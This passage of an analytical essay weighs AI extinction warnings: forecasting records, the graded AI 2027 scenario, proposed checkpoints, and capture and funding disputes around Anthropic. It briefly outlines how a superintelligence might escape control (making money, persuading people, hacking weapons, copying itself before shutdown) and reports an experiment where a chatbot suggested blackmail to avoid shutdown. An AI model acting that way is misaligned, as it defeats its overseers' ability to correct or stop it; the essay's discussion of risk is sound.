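The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They show why a good track record can't stand in for an explanation here, though it sometimes can elsewhere. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring method before we could be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. A person who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record. The same method infinitely penalises anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does well to round up.

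This is a strong argument against treating anyone's figure as a measurement, including the 5% median from the large survey of AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. They also think governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk. That expectation is itself a judgement about a probability they say nobody can estimate.

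A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies an estimate. On the figures used earlier, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 800. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the probability were lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that only those who want restrictions have to justify their figures, because the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a good principle for bans, but it has much less force against spending money on safety research, which doesn't restrict anyone. Their test for policies, that each should do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible, is also too strict. A fire extinguisher would fail it, because it isn't worth buying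 if the risk of fire is negligible.

Another reader argued that a probability of doom, such as 10%, means little until the forecaster says how much safety work it assumes. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without counting our efforts to deflect it, but nobody can leave out safety work in the same way with AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them useful.

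### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The warnings would be easier to test if certain observable events had to come before a disaster. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed some in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They think a rogue superintelligence is so unlikely to kill us all that the danger doesn't belong beside pandemics and nuclear war, but they say these events would change their assessment.

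Their main landmark is a fully automated economy. AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. Until machines can mine, ship goods, build power stations and make chips without us, a superintelligence that wiped us out would soon destroy itself too. They expect full automation to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software. Another landmark is a government giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They also point to the growth of AI's energy supply, since "data centers do not build themselves".

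*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the idea as a formal argument. The argument is that a superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints to threaten humanity, and people can intervene at each one, so people can prevent the disaster. The paper adds two more points where people can intervene: they can decide not to build such a machine, as Steven Pinker advises ("don't build one"), or they can switch it off afterwards.

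The people issuing these warnings don't think that checks applied after a superintelligence is built would stop it. A machine that plans better than we do could make money on the financial markets, persuade people to work for it, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Stopping before it is built is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to make something dangerous and then agree not to. They might not recognise the danger, since models have gained abilities that their makers didn't foresee. They also might not agree to stop. In 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined in.

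Swoboda and colleagues are persuasive about recognition and agreement. But their reply about the later checkpoints revives the critics' complaint that the warnings can't be proved wrong, because if a superintelligence can get round every obstacle unseen, the absence of warning signs is no evidence of safety. The automated economy also withstands their objections better than the other checkpoints do. A machine that broke into a missile silo would still need people to keep the chip factories running, so if it wanted to survive, it would have a strong reason to keep us alive until it could replace us, however clever it was. This reasoning doesn't cover a machine that miscalculates, or a person who uses AI to design a plague.

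The proposal is useful mainly because it makes sceptics say in advance what would worry them. If they keep to what they said, they can't dismiss an economy that runs without people as more hype when it arrives.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but some of the same people have made other forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. The best collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on particular dangers. They forecast and argued in four stages over four months, first giving their own forecasts and then joining separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For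 some other questions, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting their peers' answers.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, even though they could earn money for persuading others.

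By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

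| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results aren't independent, because general progress in language models lay behind all of them, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied. The combined ratio is probably closer to 3 or 4 than to the product of about 65, which would be powerful evidence that the experts understood AI better.

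The tournament doesn't support trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of the long-term risks. These results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. They weren't timid about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

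An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters again underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but their forecasts had improved by the second year.

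### How *AI 2027* has fared

These forecasters weren't campaigning for anything, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, more closely resemble the people critics accuse. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and their scenario describes, often month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Whatever its faults, the scenario is specific enough that many possible observations would contradict it.

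AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found in February 2026 that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI would solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by the middle of the year, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were grading their own predictions, but an outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* had similar results in April. Of 53 predictions, 27 had come true or were on schedule, 4 were behind, and the other 22 showed only early signs of coming true or were not yet due.

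Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland revised their forecasts as the evidence changed. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could take over programming moved later during 2025, to 2029, and Lifland's moved to about 2032. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed.

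In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They admitted that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%.

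This revision is done as it should be, because it states the miss as a number and sets a new date that can also be proved wrong. The evidence behind it is harder to judge, and comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can check the forecast at the end of 2027, but until then they mostly have to take the reason for it on trust.

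The title of "AI 2027" has misled people into thinking Kokotajlo and colleagues were surer of the date than they were. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, debated Kokotajlo in late November 2026, and they disagreed less than their reputations suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a burst of self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, that will be evidence for Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, for Erdil's by at least 1.6. Though a sceptic, Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control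 robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts are specific, but the abilities they describe are still very far from an economy that runs without people.

In most of the scored errors, AI improved faster than forecasters expected. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, while its authors' later model seems to have predicted progress that was too slow for 2026. So the record gives little support to the idea that forecasts of rapid progress are usually hype. It provides almost no evidence about whether fast progress ends in catastrophe, because hardly anyone has made dated forecasts about how AI systems will misbehave. *AI 2027* did predict that 2025 would bring no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users prompted them. The AI Futures Project lists Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible miss.

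### Rewriting a warning so that it could fail

Take a warning of the usual kind: "Advanced AI could one day escape human control and destroy us." No date is too late for "one day", and "could" survives any outcome. An AI safety advocate who wanted to be held to something might write this instead:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system will have copied itself onto computers outside its operator's control without anyone telling it to, and kept running there for at least a week. An independent evaluator will have confirmed this from the logs. The forecast is void if governments or companies halt the training of more capable models before then.

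The event is on the list of red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing. It would come well before extinction, so the test isn't fatal. Under the last sentence, if a pause prevents the event, the advocate can't claim the pause as a success, and a critic can't count it as a failed prediction.

The advocate should also say beforehand how much the result would matter. Suppose the advocate thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems are on course to escape our control for good. Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if they are, and a 15% chance if they aren't, since a single escape might be a fluke that engineers soon fix. A confirmed case would then multiply the odds by 4 and raise the advocate's 10% to about 31%. A sceptic who had accepted the same two chances would also have to multiply their odds by 4. If 2028 ends without a confirmed case, the odds fall by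 a little more than half, and the advocate should lower the 10% to about 5% or explain why not.

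## Who gains from warning that AI is dangerous

Few warnings about AI have clear terms, so people tend to judge the speaker instead of the forecast. When the speaker runs an AI company, critics see two ways the company could profit. Frightened legislators might pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or the fear might work as advertising, because a machine that could end civilisation sounds very capable. Critics often treat these as one motive, but they imply different behaviour. A company that wants to keep rivals out needs a law and should care a great deal about its wording, while one that wants to advertise needs only an audience and might prefer that no law ever passed.

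### Rules that keep rivals out

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, is a standard example of regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, points out that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline for the main routes). The board could refuse newcomers, whereas most proposed AI rules would affect them through cost. Suppose a law made every developer spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. That would be 0.015% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in August 2026, and 50% for a start-up earning $20 million.

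Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate by Scott Alexander that safety rules add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. The percentage may be higher for small developers, because a sum that is 1% of a leading company's training bill could be more than a small company's whole budget.

Sincere and self-interested people can back the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle described how in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought them wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that a politician could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could quietly supply money, without the two groups ever having to meet.

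A bootlegger's profits are a reason to read the law closely, but they prove nothing about the Baptists or about alcohol. Both groups want the liquor shops shut on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to raid the bootleggers' stills.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in a June 2023 essay, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. The model also fits his own side, since some libertarians oppose AI rules on principle and his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in companies that the rules would burden.

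### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in response to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

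The dispute seems to have been mainly about SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be open about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, while OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a state law only because Congress had made no progress. He wanted simple rules, like the labels on food and medicine, with thresholds to protect start-ups.

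SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would be exempt from those duties, and a $10 million bill would be about 2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. That makes SB 53 an odd choice for a firm that wants to crush start-ups, though such a firm could still have backed a mild law in the hope of helping to write a stricter one later.

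*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the quarrel resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had left his White House post, repeated the charge of capture. He warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would keep models waiting for approval while China proceeded without such constraints.

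Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. Restaurant chains probably find food safety laws easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is fair for inspections but works less well for a licence that an agency can refuse, which Sam Altman recommended to the Senate in May 2023 for the most capable models. Altman's proposal is much closer to the Civil Aeronautics Board than SB 53 is, and Sacks's argument is stronger against it.

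AI companies could also gain from a joint slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic. Amodei then argued for pacing in his own essay. In a column also published by The Patriot Post as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erickson told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". He has a point, because companies that slow down together save the cost of racing and keep their places. But if only the leaders slow down, the companies behind them catch up, so a pause would look much more like a cartel if it also froze everyone else.

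Some criticisms apply even if Amodei sincerely believes his warnings. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) argues from the left that Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI safety advocates have reason to listen, since a regulator captured by the industry would be poor protection against extinction. In a discussion of the essay *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of such regulation hadn't thought very much about this problem.

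### Danger as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings help sell AI. They suggest to customers that a system powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can also deal with their emails. They also appeal to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations, and investors who pay that much want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

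If intention doesn't matter, the theory depends on whether presenting AI as dangerous helps sell it. Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that it does. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In these commercials, companies offer to organise your book club or write your child's fan letter. They seem to think that usefulness sells AI better than danger does.

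Investors are a different audience, and Anthropic prospered while it was issuing warnings. Kahn cites a report that its annualized revenue in August 2026 was more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. The report attributes this partly to strong demand for its coding tools, which customers can try. A prospectus shows more directly what a company wants investors to believe. When Anthropic filed one in October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. This suggests that Anthropic shaded its message for at least one of the two audiences, but doesn't show which.

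Ball's explanation, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, allows the warnings to be sincere. Ball thinks technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, because their work is a product of genius, it must also be uniquely dangerous. Ball complains that journalists reporting on Coxon assumed that people who build AI must know best. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it.

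These are good reasons to question the experts more closely. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story on the public is less convincing, because his own examples include earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. And if the companies believe their myth, they are making a sincere error, not manufacturing alarm.

Kayser-Bril comes closer to alleging a strategy. He notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 on the risks of AI didn't mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while Europe was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Statement on AI Risk and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed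 to weaken the Act. He compares this with the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which he says Musk promoted to thwart a high-speed railway in California. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and pushed ahead with it, rather than planning it in a secret meeting.

Continuing to develop AI after warning about it is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, since someone who wants everyone to pause may keep working until competitors agree to pause too. Musk is harder to excuse, because he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause came out. But the warnings may have helped bring about the AI Act's duties on the most capable models, which made the Act stricter for the companies that Kayser-Bril thinks were trying to weaken it.

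### Alexander's rebuttal

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (October 2026) called all these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence on the outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. The wording could also cover a future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to machines.

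People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, received responses from 15% of 18,459 working addresses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisers worked hard to reduce this bias, and that a larger rival survey had a response rate of only 4%. If the 2024 round had the same 15% rate, and none of the non-respondents would have put the risk at 10% or more, the true share of researchers who hold that view would be only about 8%. If non-respondents would have answered as respondents did, the share would be over half. The true figure is probably much nearer to half, because most people ignore surveys for reasons such as lack of time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 16.2% for 2023, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high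 estimates.

Newer surveys suggest that the worry hasn't faded. In one, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The bar for a catastrophe was low, since $100 billion in losses would qualify and a bad hurricane can cost that much. One of the risks they rated most severe was the centralisation of power, which Sacks also says he fears.

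Alexander adds that neither Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, nor Yoshua Bengio works for a major AI company, while Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at the British government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that we all die at about 50%.

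Alexander lists worried people but doesn't compare outsiders' and insiders' answers to the same question, so his list can't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. But if companies had invented the alarm, academics with nothing to sell should be much calmer than they are.

His historical evidence is better. In October 2013, Amodei had a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to stop superintelligence from destroying humanity. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations could cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking,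 "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, OpenAI had both people with sincere concerns and people seeking profit, like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers.

Amodei's concern about AI dates from 2013, eight years before he helped found Anthropic, so he did not invent the danger to sell shares in the company. Altman's case is less clear. He wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he helped found OpenAI that December and could already have had something like it in mind. Even if Amodei was sincere in 2013, he might choose his words today with regulators and investors in mind.

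The argument that the plot would be dumb is the weakest of the three, but it has some force. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, and Kayser-Bril himself says the nuclear industry always did. Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. The public is certainly hostile. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

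But the extinction warnings may not be the main cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in the spring on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety. People in that research ranked existential risk lowest among their potential concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" and admitted that AI companies hadn't delivered on their big promises. Companies also sometimes carry out foolish plans, so a plot's foolishness makes it less likely but not "clearly false".

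A better test would compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. If they manufactured the alarm, they should sound more frightened in public. Coxon reports the opposite in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He is a single witness with a cause to promote, but internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could confirm or refute his account.

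### Exaggeration and selection

Alexander's evidence is about whether people believe in the danger, but someone who believes in it can still exaggerate. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then drew 10 million views. ControlAI, a British group, paid for videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Campaigners have a reason to keep choosing more frightening titles when those draw much larger audiences, though neither example shows that anyone invented the danger.

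Selection can also make a group more alarmed than the evidence warrants, even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 graduates think AI is likely to be catastrophic. If 5% of those 100 go into AI safety, but only 1% of the others do, the field gets 5 worried recruits and 9 calm ones. The worried make up 36% of the recruits but only 10% of the graduates, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the audience's median estimate of that risk was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come. The audience's estimates also assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded.

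Amodei's early fears support his sincerity, but they also mean that he brought those fears into the industry. If Anthropic attracts people who already share them, agreement among its staff is weaker evidence of danger than agreement among people who arrived with no opinion. Employees who came to fear AI because of what they saw at work would be better witnesses.

### Money on both sides

Critics also point to the movement's money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. More recently, advocates have tried to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that drew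 1.8 million views, compared with about 8,000 for the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators and requires 60% of their content during that time to be about AI's effects on society.

Campaigners need money whether or not they are honest, but some donors to the AI safety movement could also profit from Anthropic's success. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates don't raise the alarm in order to help AI companies, but he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose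 measures that would hurt them.

By early 2026, the industry's opponents of regulation had larger election funds. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme for creators spends $1.2 million a year, about 1% of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. However, the institute received a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 that was then worth about $665 million.

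Some people who make the charge of manufactured alarm have their own interests at stake. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts on X, from dozens of accounts that criticised AI safety advocates, into nine lines of attack. Each line surged after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future, and Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The surge alone proves little, since people who sincerely disagreed with Coxon would also have posted after he became famous. Because Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, his results can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. He also found loud critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left.

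Brockman's donations count against the claim that AI companies in general want strict rules. OpenAI is one of the largest AI firms and should benefit as much as Anthropic from keeping small rivals out, but Brockman, its president, has spent millions of dollars fighting regulation. Critics need to explain why only Anthropic would see the advantage, or else accuse the companies of wanting weak rules.

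### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

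Critics use "capture" for two aims, shutting out rivals and avoiding strict oversight, but a company would likely write a different bill for each. The table compares what a company would do to pursue each aim with what it would do if it mainly feared a catastrophe.

| What Anthropic did | If it mainly fears catastrophe | If it wants to shut out rivals | If it wants light rules for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
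| Supported SB 53, which spares small developers its heaviest duties | Expected | Unexpected | Possible, since the law is mild |
| Let evaluators work without a licence | Unexpected, unless licences would cause delay | Unexpected, since scarce licences would hurt small firms most | Expected |
| Let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent | Expected only as a compromise | Unexpected, since a powerful gatekeeper would be more useful | Expected |
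| Proposed to override some state laws | Expected if the federal rules are as strong | Possible | Expected |

The draft counts against Sacks's version of the charge, which is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. The draft is more consistent with a company that wants light rules for itself than with one that mainly fears a catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic also pressed California's legislators to soften enforcement in a bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor later vetoed.

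A sincere company might still have written a weak draft, because Trump opposed federal AI legislation and a weak law could have seemed better than none. As a guess, suppose the chance of writing a draft this weak was 30% for a company that mainly feared catastrophe, 60% for one that wanted light rules, and 10% for one that wanted to shut out rivals. The leak would then double the odds that Anthropic wanted light rules rather than mainly safety, and triple the odds of sincerity over Sacks's theory that it wanted to shut out rivals. The motives can coexist, since an executive can fear superintelligence and also think his own company needs less supervision than the others.

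### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the Statement on AI Risk, released another statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

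One would expect a company that only wanted to make money to race. Anthropic's founders might also race if they thought that someone would build superintelligence anyway and that more careful people should get there first. The dropped commitments are harder to reconcile with sincerity, because promises to pause matter most when competitors are close behind. Still, a company that feared AI could drop them if it thought that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

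The statement is better evidence about AI safety advocates than about Anthropic. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump have accused the advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. If advocates were working for the company, they would probably not have attacked it the day before its shares were due to start trading on 19 November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). The attack also threatened the value of shares that some of the movement's donors had bought.

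Advocates who sincerely feared superintelligence would criticise any company that raced towards it, including one that shared their fears. But the same criticism could benefit a rival, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many people fear extinction, because the signatories included accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and Steven Pinker. Alexander recounts that Pinker had argued only weeks earlier that AI might not be so dangerous.

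## Who answers for a warning that turns out false

The organisers of the November statement wanted to hold Anthropic to its promises, and critics ask who will hold the organisers, and everyone else who warns of extinction, to their predictions. The complaint that nobody is accountable can mean three things: that forecasters lose nothing when they are wrong, that international bodies and expert panels gain power without answering to voters, or that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to avoid answering for the harm they do now. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a forecaster who loses nothing by being wrong may have no power over anyone, and a company could use a real danger to distract people from a faulty product.

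### Prophets who keep their reputations

Thomas Sowell, whose four-part pattern critics see in the AI warnings, calls experts who get away with failed predictions "Teflon prophets" in *The Vision of the Anointed* (1995). *Blurred Vision*, Reason's review of the book, mentions two of his examples. Paul Ehrlich predicted scarcity and mass starvation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described large American corporations as invulnerable to market forces, shortly before several big airlines, newspapers and retailers went bankrupt.

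Ehrlich is a good example. In 1990 he lost $576.07 in his bet on the price of metals, but he also won a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. But a few selected examples can't show that people who raise alarms escape the consequences of being wrong more easily than anyone else. Sowell would also have to count the alarmists whose careers suffered and those who wrongly said all was well. Galbraith arguably belongs in the second group, because he wrongly thought the big companies were safe.

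People who dismiss an extinction risk have even less to fear from being wrong. Critics can still confront Hubinger in 2036 if his warning proves false, but if Yann LeCun is wrong to call such people scaremongers and the worst happens, nobody will be alive to criticize him. A successful warning can also look like a false one, because if governments heed it and the disaster doesn't come, some people will say it was never going to. So anyone who cares only about their reputation has a reason to play down extinction, and the lack of penalties should produce false reassurance as well as false alarms.

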